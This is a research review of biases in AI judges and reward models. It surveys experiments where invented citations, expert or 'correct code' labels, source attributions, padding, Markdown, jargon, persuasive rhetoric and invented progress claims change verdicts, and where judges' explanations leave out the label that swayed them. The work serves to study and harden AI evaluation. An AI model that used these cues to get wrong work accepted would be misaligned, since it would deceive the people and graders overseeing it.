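Researchers have tested judges with invented references since at least 2024, when Guiming Chen and colleagues compared people and language models as judges in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*. Fake references swayed both, according to the summary by Lukassen and colleagues. Later that year, Ye and colleagues included authority bias among the twelve biases in their benchmark CALM (Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases). They define it as a tendency to give more credibility to statements by authority figures, regardless of the evidence.

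The CALM test of authority uses 150 questions, each with two answers. A language model invents a source for one answer, and the judge compares the pair with and without that source. In Ye and colleagues' example, the source is a made-up book about comparing decimals, cited for the claim that 3.11 is greater than 3.8. CALM's judges favoured answers with citations.

When Lukassen and colleagues repeated the test in October 2026, they found that most of the citations in CALM's released file belonged to other answers, apparently because someone had mixed them up after generating them. The file also always put the better answer first, so a judge that preferred the first answer would look accurate. The team generated new citations with the same model and shuffled the order of the answers.

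The new citations are of three kinds: a book with an author, year and page number, a web address, and a quotation from a famous politician or scientist. Each citation appears once on the worse answer and once on the better one, which gives 900 prompts per judge. The judges are two models from 2024 and five from 2026. Their instructions tell them to disregard the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants that wrote them, but do not mention citations. Accuracy is the share of verdicts for the answer that the dataset marks as preferred:

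| Judge | No citation | Citation on worse answer | Citation on better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 59% | 47% | 65% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 62% | 75% | 48% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59% | 94% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71% | 90% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67% | 89% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67% | 88% | 31% |
| Median of the five 2026 judges | 67% | 89% | 31% |

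All five judges from 2026 were less likely to pick an answer when it had the citation, much as they were when the better answer was padded. Their median accuracy was 67% without any citation, 89% with the citation on the worse answer, and 31%, well below chance, with it on the better one. The quality of the answers still mattered, but not enough to outweigh the citation. The median judge picked the cited answer in 31% of pairs when it was better and 11% when it was worse.

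The excess, which excludes changes that also occur when the same prompt is sent again, was 26 to 35 points for these judges when the citation was on the better answer. It was 9 to 32 points when the citation was on the worse answer, partly because the judges already rejected that answer in about two-thirds of pairs, so a citation there had fewer verdicts left to change. When the better answer had the citation, the median judge kept about 60% of its original verdicts if the citation was a quotation or a book, compared with 69% if it was a web address.

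GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only judge that still rewarded citations. Even the same version of GPT-4o that had served as a CALM judge now marked them down. The reversal between 2024 and 2026 may therefore be due partly to the new citations and the shuffled order, not only to changes in the judges.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each answer and no explanation. The models' median accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer and fell to 41% when it was on the better one. A citation on the better answer reversed even confident verdicts, which suggests that citations don't only affect close decisions. Most of the cues in the experiment mainly affected close decisions, reversing 30% of the verdicts that a model had given with a probability below 0.6 but only 3% of those above 0.9.

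Lukassen and colleagues concede that judges may still be right to prefer answers without these invented citations. Some are implausible, such as a 1994 interview in which Nelson Mandela describes the last step in a young bird's development. The questions come from a set that includes role play and programming, where even a genuine citation could look out of place. The instructions also ask judges to consider accuracy, and an answer with a made-up source contains a falsehood that its rival may not. The preference is harder to defend when judges are supposed to assess a dose, since 0.5 mg is the right dose whether or not the answer cites a fictitious textbook.

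### Genuine citations

If the judges were detecting fakes, they should not change their verdicts on answers with genuine sources. Lukassen and colleagues say that only a test with real citations could settle this. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) ran a fairly similar test, although their models responded to claims and did not grade answers. They paired true and false claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine with genuine and invented citations. Seven models responded to the claims, and another model, given the correct labels, marked each response as right or wrong.

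Adding an invented citation to a true claim made all seven models err more often, by 3 to 22 percentage points. A genuine citation increased errors in six of them, by about 3 to 16 points. For GPT 5.4 mini, an OpenAI model, the increase was 19.6 points with an invented citation and 15.6 with a genuine one, so the model does not appear to have learned to detect fake citations. The prestige of the journal and the nationality suggested by the author's surname made almost no difference.

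Three of the models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini, made fewer errors on false claims when the claims had an invented citation. Three others made slightly more, and one hardly changed. Without citations, Claude Haiku 4.5 erred on 32.1% of true claims and 17.0% of false ones. With an invented citation, the first rate rose to 47.1% and the second fell by 6.5 points. If each error counts as a wrong verdict on the claim, the signal-detection formulas show that the model became more inclined to reject any claim with a citation (its criterion rose from about 0.25 to 0.59) but no better at telling true claims from false ones (its discriminability hardly moved, from 1.42 to 1.33).

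In this experiment, however, "genuine" means only that the cited publication exists. Half of all citations come from a different field than the claim, and those for general knowledge come from the other three fields. A model could reasonably reject a claim about geography that cites a medical paper. The effect was also largest for general knowledge, where error rates reached 78% on true claims with invented citations, and smallest for law. No experiment here compares how judges treat a right answer citing a real source that supports it with how they treat a wrong answer citing a real source that does not. A developer would need that comparison before deciding whether to let a judge see citations.

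### Claims that an expert has checked the answer

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, provide a more direct test of deference, because every answer in their main experiment is wrong. They took questions from six mathematics collections, up to 100 from each, and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors in calculation, logic or notation. Fourteen judges then scored each solution from 0 to 5 without a reference answer. They scored it again after the researchers had added a sentence claiming that a mathematics expert had checked it or helped with it. Averaging the six reported scores for each judge gives these results:

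| Judge | Average score for wrong solutions | Change with the expert claim |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.99 | +0.36 |
| Qwen 2.5 1B | 3.70 | +0.32 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 3.65 | +0.19 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.15 | +0.19 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 4.13 | +0.16 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.43 | +0.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.51 | +0.05 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3.38 | +0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.04 | +0.02 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.87 | +0.01 |
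| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.91 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 3.05 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.00 | −0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.80 | −0.16 |

Hwang and colleagues report that the expert claim raised the score in 18 of 24 comparisons for their four main judges (the two largest Qwen models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o). These increases were very small on a five-point scale. Most were under a tenth of a point, and the largest was a quarter of a point. GPT-4o's score fell on five of the six collections. The largest average rise was for Llama 3.2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model that is an unlikely choice of judge. Most of that rise comes from a single collection of 40 competition problems, where its score went from 3.07 to 4.69.

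A rise of 0.05 could matter for a solution just below a pass mark, but few solutions will be that close. The scores given without the expert claim are a bigger problem. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave wrong solutions an average of 4.15 out of 5 without it. Some of that credit is fair, because the instructions also reward clear reasoning and completeness, and a solution with one arithmetic slip may deserve partial credit. But most of the judges' errors came from leniency or ignorance, and the expert claim added little.

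Hwang and colleagues conclude that larger models are not much less vulnerable to persuasion, based on pooled results for the expert claim and six other techniques, such as flattery and appeals to pity. But in Qwen 2.5, the only family that covers a wide range of sizes, the rise in score from the expert claim alone shrinks steadily, from 0.32 points at 1 billion parameters to 0.03 at 72 billion. The Llama models show no such pattern, so this is suggestive at best.

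Combining techniques had more effect. With Qwen 2.5 14B as the judge, the expert claim and an appeal to the judge's earlier verdicts together raised scores by 0.20 to 0.29 points. When the same judge compared pairs of solutions to 100 problems, adding the expert claim to the first solution in each pair raised its share of wins from 36% to 41%. Most of the additional wins came from ties, and the second solution's share fell by only one percentage point.

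The experiment never adds the expert claim to a correct solution, and it has no neutral extra sentence for comparison. Some of the changes it found are so small that adding any sentence might produce them.

### Expert and beginner labels

Computer code lets researchers test a credential on material that is definitely right or wrong. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected 200 correct and 200 incorrect programs in each of five languages, all written by people for entry-level programming contests. At the top of each program, they added a one-line comment that attributed the code to an expert or to a beginner, or contained only the words "correct code". A comment does not affect how a program runs. The judges saw the task and the program, reasoned step by step, and marked it correct or incorrect.

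The table gives the change in the share of incorrect programs that each judge accepted, in percentage points, averaged over the five languages:

| Judge | Expert label | Beginner label | "Correct code" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +2.1 | −6.3 | +11.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.9 | −5.2 | +8.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.3 | −4.0 | +9.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.1 | −4.0 | +24.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.2 | −6.2 | +16.8 |
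| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.1 | −0.8 | +22.5 |

The expert label had almost no effect. This is surprising because the expert comments also included a claim that the code was right, yet the two words "correct code" were far more effective. The judges may have read the longer comments as advertising, or they may have taken the short one for an existing verdict. Moon and colleagues tested neither explanation.

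A beginner label had a larger effect than an expert one. With the beginner label, GPT-4o accepted fewer incorrect programs but also rejected about 5 percentage points more of the correct ones. The increase in rejected correct programs was about 12 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 14 for GPT-4o mini. The beginner comments also warned that the code might contain mistakes, so the judges were reacting to more than the writer's inexperience.

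CodeLlama-34B, a model trained specially for programming, was the exception. It accepted 79% of incorrect Python programs when they had no comment and 92% when they carried the expert label. Its training in code did not protect it from the label's influence, and it accepted too many incorrect programs to be a good judge even without the label.

An endorser's level of expertise can affect how much a model favours the endorsement. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) tested language models on questions in science, law and medicine, with endorsements from people at four levels of expertise. The models' bias towards an endorsement increased with the endorser's expertise, even though the questions had fixed, objective answers. As in the experiment by Khurana and colleagues, the models were solving the questions, not grading someone else's solution. An endorsement may influence a model more when it has to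 produce an answer itself than when it has a program or a proof to inspect.

### Verdicts that source labels change without a mention

In *The Silent Judge* (2025), Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani tested whether the reasons AI judges usually give for their verdicts reveal when a label has influenced them. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to general questions from Reddit and 100 pairs of creative texts. A note after each text attributed it to an expert (Reddit answers only), a human, a language model or an unknown source. The researchers then swapped the two notes in each pair and changed nothing else.

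Both judges preferred answers attributed to experts over those attributed to other humans, then language models, then unknown sources. GPT-4o chose the first answer 18 percentage points more often when the notes attributed it to an expert and the second to an unknown source than when the attributions were swapped. The difference was 7 points when the notes attributed the answers to a human and an unknown source. With 100 pairs, that is a net change of seven verdicts, so the exact sizes are uncertain. Neither answer in a pair is known to be wrong, so these figures don't measure how often the judges accepted errors.

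Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the experiment to six judges and counted how often the judges' explanations mentioned the source label. The judges showed the same order of preference and also favored answers by writers described as educated. They mentioned the label in 0% to 2% of their explanations, and attributed their choices to the content of the answers instead.

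The instructions asked only for a concise reason, so a judge may have left out a minor factor to keep its answer short. But the judges in the code experiment wrote out their reasoning at greater length, and it could also fail to account for the verdict. Moon and colleagues describe cases in which a judge reasoned soundly about an incorrect program with an expert label and then declared it correct anyway, so a person who checked only the reasoning would find nothing wrong.

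A judge that mentions a label in its explanation may still be swayed by it. Marioriyad and colleagues also labelled answers as dating from 1950 or 2025. On the factual questions, Gemma 3 27B mentioned the date in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3-235B in 57%, yet swapping the dates shifted their choices by 37 and 32 points. Newer judges may be better at disregarding such information. In an example from Lukassen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 notes a claim that 90% of people prefer the worse answer, says that popularity is no measure of accuracy, and picks the better one. Across the whole test, though, the claimed majorities changed 6 more of every 100 verdicts than chance would.

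*Label Over Logic?* (2026) compared how source labels affect people's and language models' judgments of fallacious arguments, and found a larger bias in people. Among the 415 participants who correctly identified the label they had seen, the average overall rating was 3.90 when the label named a human source, 3.14 when it named an AI, and 3.02 in the control group. A human reviewer who sees the same labels as the AI judge is therefore not an independent check on it. Removing the labels before the review, or swapping them and asking again, would give a better check.

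## Technical vocabulary, length and formatting

Technical vocabulary, length and formatting are part of the answer, so they are harder to remove before grading than a source label, which anyone can delete without changing the answer. Technical vocabulary, or jargon, means specialist terms used where everyday words would do. Length becomes a cue when an answer is padded with words that add no information. Formatting covers headings, bullet points, bold type and typeset equations. Language models usually produce it with Markdown, a simple set of symbols that software displays as headings and lists.

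Technical vocabulary, length and formatting can also improve an answer. "Intramuscular" rules out an injection just under the skin, but "into the thigh" does not. A longer answer about anaphylaxis may add that the patient should lie flat, and numbered steps are easier to follow in an emergency than a paragraph. A judge that favours the longer or more technical answer may therefore be right, and it defers only if the presentation leads it to accept a wrong dose.

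### Pairs that differ in one feature

To separate a feature from the content, researchers make counterfactual pairs, two versions of one answer that ideally differ only in that feature. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs for length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, vagueness and flattery. They used the double rewriting that Reber and colleagues had proposed. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, and the judges compared the two rewrites.

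Even this method doesn't guarantee that only one feature changes. In the researchers' example for length, the short answer is that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version also names jogging and cycling, recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions the hormone cortisol, so it is more informative as well as longer. In the example for jargon, a plain remark about healthy body weight becomes "promotes adipocyte lipolysis for BMI normalization", which adds the claim that exercise works by helping fat cells break down their fat. The jargon prompts also specify different audiences, technically proficient for one version and non-expert for the other.

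Clumsy rewriting can create a false effect. In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) wrote assertive and hedged versions of short factual answers in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. GPT-4o mini graded them against the reference answer. In a pilot with 80 items, it accepted 95% of the correct assertive answers but only 60% of the correct hedged ones. Some of the Hindi sentences were unnatural or ambiguous. After the researchers simplified the wording and enlarged the set to 5,120 items, the judge accepted 99.84% of the correct assertive answers and 99.92% of the correct hedged ones. The pilot used only five questions, so the change of questions may explain part of the difference.

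### What reward models and people preferred

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, trained on the same public collection of preferences, and three prompted judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. To test the effects of jargon, length and structure, they used 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots. Three crowd workers from Prolific, based in the United States or the United Kingdom, compared each pair of answers, and the majority decided. The workers had to speak fluent English and pass a test of AI-related tasks, but they did not need a qualification in the question's subject.

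The table shows the reward models' results. Miscalibration is the share of pairs on which a model's choice differed from the majority's. The range for length is the widest consistent with the other published figures.

| Feature | Reward models chose the version with more of it | People chose it | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | above 50% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | roughly 26% to 44% |
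| Structure | 89.5% | about as often | about 15% |

Reward models chose the jargon-laden version 47.5% of the time, so their high miscalibration on jargon doesn't reflect a preference for it. People chose that version only 20.9% of the time. If the models' choices had been unrelated to people's, the two would have disagreed on about 49% of pairs (0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209). They disagreed slightly more often than that, so a reward model's choice gave no indication of which version people would prefer. Structure produced little disagreement because both people and models tended to choose the more structured version.

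These are lay readers' preferences, and a physician might well prefer the technical version of a clinical answer. The crowd workers also disagreed with each other. The published agreement rates imply that only about a third of the majority verdicts on jargon were unanimous, and about a sixth of those on length.

Miscalibration also exceeded 50% for vague answers, which in this test touch on many aspects of a subject and explain none of them. The reward models chose the vague version about 61% of the time. The questions were about language processing research, so three of the researchers, who are experts in that field, rated the answers themselves. In their published example, the human majority preferred an answer with specific technical details, while a model preferred one that listed "multifaceted" research areas and "ongoing challenges". A vague answer makes fewer claims that a judge could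 find wrong, which might help a weak answer pass.

The three prompted judges differed from people most on length and vagueness, and less on jargon. None of these pairs contains a known error, so the experiment measures the judges' preferences, not whether they accept wrong answers.

### Padding now counts against an answer

The evidence on length in current judges comes mainly from the bias tests that Lukassen and colleagues repeated in October 2026. The padding test uses the 500 mathematics and science questions on which both answers are correct and one is clearer. GPT-4-Turbo padded the answers with sentences that were relevant but redundant, under instructions to add no new information. One padded solution to a problem about the price of a pen ends, "Thus, it can be firmly concluded that the pen costs exactly $1." Accuracy here is the share of verdicts for the clearer answer:

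| Judge | No padding | Padding on worse answer | Padding on better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 98% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 97% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 98% | 87% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 99% | 81% |
| Median of the five 2026 judges | 97% | 98% | 85% |

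GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, whether better or worse, despite the instruction to disregard length. All five judges from 2026 were less likely to choose the better answer when it was padded. Padding it changed 10 to 19 more of every 100 verdicts than repeating the prompt did. Padding the worse answer made almost no difference, because the judges already rejected that answer nearly every time.

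The 2026 judges may be right to switch to the other answer when the better one is padded, since it was better mainly because it was clearer, and padding makes it less clear. Either way, a judge that penalizes padding when both answers are correct is unlikely to reward it when one is wrong.

Judges from 2025 were divided. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026), which shares only its title with the 2024 paper on leniency, compared five of them on 50 pairs of answers. The short versions averaged 64 words and the long ones 178, with elaboration but supposedly no new facts. A fair judge should have called each pair a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one:

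| Judge | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With 50 pairs, Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of only six verdicts. In 16 pairs, the version meant to be longer was actually shorter than the original, and Soumik scored those pairs by their actual lengths.

Soumik also tested whether the judges could recognise useful length. When 25 thorough answers were compared with copies cut to about 40% of their length, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. So the judges that preferred long answers could recognise completeness, as could Claude, which slightly preferred brevity.

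Google's Flash models scored longer answers higher in 2025 but scored padded answers lower in 2026. This is consistent with a real change in the judges, but a single judge could also reward elaboration and penalise repetition.

### Markdown still attracts judges

Formatting had a larger effect than length on most of Soumik's judges. Each of 50 pairs had the same content in Markdown and in plain prose, and the judges saw the pairs in both orders. A positive score again means a preference for the version with the cue:

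| Judge | All topics | Mathematics | Factual questions | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.90 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.80 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.70 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | +0.40 | −0.45 |

A score of +1.00 means that the judge chose Markdown every time. Each topic has only ten questions, but most judges clearly prefer formatting most strongly in mathematics and factual answers, where specialists are also most likely to use it.

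Whether this preference is a fault depends on how much formatting helps the reader, and the evidence from people conflicts. Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs and chose Markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. The two people agreed on only 53% of pairs, which suggests that they saw little difference, but two raters are too few to settle the matter. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, however, crowd workers liked structured answers about as much as the reward models did. GPT-4o had been told to make those answers "more structured", which may have improved their organisation as well as their appearance.

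### When the polished answer is wrong

In all these comparisons, neither answer was wrong. A cue can strongly influence a judge's choice between two correct answers without leading it to accept an error. In Datta and Baitalik's experiment, when both answers were correct, the judge chose the assertive one over the hedged one in 1,276 of 1,280 comparisons, although it could have declared a tie. When the assertive answer was wrong and the hedged one was right, it chose the wrong one in only 2 of 1,280.

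That judge had the reference answer and the questions were simple, so wrong answers should have been easy to reject. The contrast is still a reason not to take Soumik's +1.00 for Markdown as evidence that Markdown would get a wrong solution accepted.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, crossed presentation with correctness to test reward models. The benchmark has 1,327 prompts in chat, mathematics, code and safety, each with an acceptable response and an unacceptable one. In chat, the researchers induced GPT-4o to insert factual errors, and human annotators checked that the errors were there. In mathematics and code, they sampled several GPT-4o responses and kept one right and one wrong. Every response comes in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. Comparing each version of the right response with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons,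 which the benchmark groups into three accuracies:

- Easy: the right response has the more elaborate style.
- Normal: both have the same style.
- Hard: the wrong response has the more elaborate style.

In one example, a reward model scored sentences about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat is both alive and dead until someone looks. It gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to a false version that replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". Adding a few words about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the false sentence's score to 4.66, higher than the correct sentence's.

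The best of nearly 40 reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, had an accuracy of 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. Guessing would give 50%, so on hard comparisons the wrong response's style almost exactly offset the right response's correctness. Its accuracy on hard comparisons was only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, so style outweighed correctness there. The bias was common, but SOLAR-10.7B, another model in the top 20, did better on hard comparisons (69.4%) than on easy ones (57.5%), so it apparently gave elaborate answers lower scores.

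Removing the Markdown from the acceptable safety responses cut their average length from 385 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) to 172. Markup is unlikely to account for more than half of a response, so the rewriting probably removed some content too, which would mean the three styles differ in content as well as style. Researchers still use the benchmark to develop reward models, as in *AdaJudge* (2026) and *Patterning in Practice* (2026), but the 2024 accuracies don't show how current reward models perform.

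Judges that grade answers about images have a similar weakness. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports accuracies above 65% on a set where the wrong answer looked more informative in 32% of pairs. When the researchers raised that share to half, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. The judges must therefore have chosen the wrong answer in most of the pairs where it looked more informative. A judge can appear fairly accurate just because the better answer usually looks more informative.

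Judges that can easily check the content do much better. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* includes 500 school mathematics problems on which the wrong solution has headings, typeset equations and a boxed result, while the right one is in plain text. In one problem, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas. The polished solution calculates 45% of 200, takes that as the number of pears, and puts a total of 290 in the box instead of 490. The judges had to pick the correct solution without explaining their choice. The same work also tested them on 500 problems designed to reveal a preference for long solutions:

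| Judge | Right solution chosen: formatting test | Right solution chosen: length test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.6% | 94.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 95.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 91.2% | 76.4% |

These tests have no version without the cue, so some of the errors may be mistakes in arithmetic. But the error rates still put an upper limit on how often the cue misled a judge. Formatting can have misled Claude Opus 4.6 in at most 2.4% of pairs. For length, the limit is much higher for Gemma, the smallest of the three, at 23.6%. Formatting now seems to get few wrong answers accepted when a judge can solve the problem itself. On a difficult proof or an unfamiliar drug, the judge has less knowledge of its own to weigh against the formatting, and Soumik's results give reason to expect some effect there.

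Scholarly language misled the judges far more in the same work. The researchers rewrote false answers from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, with invented citations and academic phrases such as "empirically validated", and rewrote the true answers in casual language. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the true answer in 78.8% of pairs, gpt-oss-120b in 71.2% and Gemma in 51.0%, which is no better than guessing. In a separate test on the same benchmark, where the false answers were merely assertive and the true ones hedged, the three judges scored 99.0%, 92.4% and 92.8% respectively. A lack of factual knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain the lower scores.

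These results don't show that vocabulary was responsible, because the false answers also had citations. They also seem to conflict with the finding by Lukassen and colleagues that current judges avoid answers with invented citations. In that study, the citation followed the answer in parentheses, whereas here it was part of the claim, which may look more natural. Some pairs are also poor tests. One question asks what link a paper by Andrew Wakefield on autism confirmed. The false answer describes what Wakefield's retracted paper claimed, while the true one says that there is no link between the MMR vaccine and autism and adds "not totally sure though". A judge might choose the false answer because it addresses the question more directly.

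Other evidence on vocabulary is thin and mixed. Lukassen and colleagues cite a test in which Jev, a typed decision model, showed no preference for longer answers but lost 8.8 points of accuracy when the rejected answer had more elaborate wording. The padding test in their own material points weakly the other way. The 2026 judges nearly always chose the better answer in that test, where one of the "worse" answers describes a longer walk through a zoo as "an elongated duration of ambulation". However, pompous words for a walk are easier to see through than a clinical term that fits its sentence.

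Padding is the cue whose effect has most clearly reversed. It now tends to count against an answer with current judges, although a smaller model such as Gemma may still accept a long wrong solution. Formatting still sways judges when two answers are otherwise equal, but it seems to have much less effect than it once did when an answer contains errors that a judge can check. Technical vocabulary is the most likely of the three to get a wrong specialist answer accepted. The main evidence is that scholarly wording and citations together misled even Claude Opus 4.6 in up to a fifth of pairs, though it is still unknown how much effect the wording would have without the citations.

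## Plausible explanations attached to wrong answers

A plausible explanation supports one answer with reasons that sound right. An example is "One millilitre of 1 in 1,000 adrenaline contains 1 mg, and an adult needs 5 ml, so the dose is 5 mg." The strength and the multiplication are correct, but the volume is ten times too large.

The explanation fits only a dose of 5 mg, whereas tone and rhetoric can be added to any dose. "The dose is unquestionably 5 mg" adds assurance, and "No responsible clinician would hesitate to give 5 mg" adds pressure, but both sentences would read just as well with a different number. The explanation also contains a claim about volume that a judge could check, which is why human examiners often ask to see the working.

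### The same answer with and without an explanation

Cai and colleagues measured the effect of such explanations in October 2026 with a benchmark called JUPE (Judge Under Plausible Explanation). Its questions are about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models report things that are not there. GPT-5.4 mini answered 84 of the 180 questions in the main set correctly and 96 incorrectly, so the wrong answers are ordinary mistakes by a capable model. Fourteen judges then saw the image, question and answer, but no reference answer, and chose one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". They graded each answer both without an explanation and with different explanations attached.

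GPT-5.4 mini wrote the explanations too, mostly in 80 to 100 words. For a plain justification, it received the image and the answer and explained why the answer was right, under instructions not to invent visual details. The step-by-step reasoning is what it wrote before giving its answer. For the persuasive versions, it rewrote that reasoning using each of 41 techniques, from citing evidence to flattery and threats.

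There were also two controls. The empty explanation mentions "key visual elements" without naming any. The mismatched explanation is the reasoning for another question from the same domain, so it has the right vocabulary but supports a different answer. These are the averages over the 14 judges:

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected (CRR) | Right answers rejected (IRR) | Change in criterion, c | Change in discriminability, d' |
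|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | – | – |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Empty | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

The judges accepted 57.6% of the wrong answers even without an explanation, which reflects leniency or ignorance. Adding a plain justification raised that to 70.3% because the judges deferred to it.

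The explanations also made the judges accept more right answers, so accuracy fell only from 58.3% to about 56.5%. On average, the judges became more willing to accept any answer that came with an explanation, as shown by a clear fall in their criterion. The small changes in discriminability, their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, were well within the range of chance.

Plausible explanations also changed verdicts that the judges had been sure of. Of the wrong answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect", 36% to 39% passed once they had a plausible explanation, and 23% became "definitely correct". Only 10% passed with the empty explanation, and some of those verdicts might have changed anyway.

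The controls also show that judges don't simply reward an answer for having an explanation. The empty text made them slightly stricter. The mismatched text made all 14 judges much stricter, and they rejected more than half of the right answers that came with it. They evidently graded the answer and the explanation together, although the prompt asked only whether the final answer was correct.

### Support and rhetoric

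Persuasive explanations lowered CRR no more than plain ones did. Cai and colleagues had three language models rate the rhetoric in each explanation from 1 to 5, based on how far it went beyond describing the evidence. Plain justifications averaged 1.52, and the 41 persuasive techniques ranged from about 1.8 to 3.0. Across the techniques, the correlation between this rating and the fall in CRR was zero.

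Threats had the highest rhetoric rating and packing in information had the lowest, yet they lowered the CRR by similar amounts, 15.2 and 14.4 points. Expert endorsement lowered it by 13.9 points, only about a point more than a plain justification did. Of the techniques, an appeal to positive emotion lowered it the least, by 9.1 points.

However, the instructions required every persuasive version to keep the original evidence and inferences. The experiment therefore shows that moderate rhetoric adds nothing to an argument that already supports the answer, but it didn't test rhetoric without an argument. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote the reasoning of web-browsing agents and left their actions unchanged. Purely stylistic rewrites raised wrong acceptances by 5 to 10 points, while invented claims of progress raised them by 20 to 30 points for two of the judges.

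Length alone does not explain the effect of supporting detail either. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* measured how much more accurate judges were when the more informative of two answers was right than when it was wrong. For GPT-4o the gap was 59.0 points on one benchmark, and still 44.6 points after the researchers equalised the lengths of the answers.

Other tests by Cai and colleagues suggest that the support need not come from a particular model, or even be in words. Plain justifications by Gemini 3 Flash lowered the mean CRR by 12.4 points, almost exactly as much as those by GPT-5.4 mini. On a separate set of 120 questions about everyday scenes, explanations by Grok 4.6 lowered the CRR from 73.0% to 57.5%. Drawing a red box around the object the answer named lowered it further, to 50.3%, although the box only shows where the object is.

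The judges' reliance on text was clearest when the image was blank. In that case, eleven judges accepted 40% of wrong answers given without an explanation and 63% of those given with a plain justification. The justifications described details of a picture the judges could not see.

### Which judges resisted

The open models were much more susceptible than the proprietary ones. The CRR of the eight open judges, which have 2 to 32 billion parameters, fell by about 20 points with each kind of support. The CRR of four of the six proprietary judges fell by 4 to 13 points, while the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers than they did without support.

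On the medical questions, adding a plain justification lowered the average CRR from 36.5% to 27.1%. The open judges account for all of that fall, since their average dropped from 40% to 22% while the proprietary average rose from 31% to 34%. The rise may well be chance, because there were only 47 wrong medical answers, and the rate rose for three of the six proprietary judges and fell for the other three. But the proprietary judges accepted about two-thirds of the wrong medical answers with or without an explanation, which is a worse problem than the explanation's effect.

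Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna resisted in different ways. Pro's criterion rose by 0.11 or 0.12 with every kind of support and with the empty explanation, so the content apparently had little effect. Pro also reacted least to the mismatched explanations. Its CRR was 61.5% without an explanation, the second highest of the 14, and 67.7% with a plain justification.

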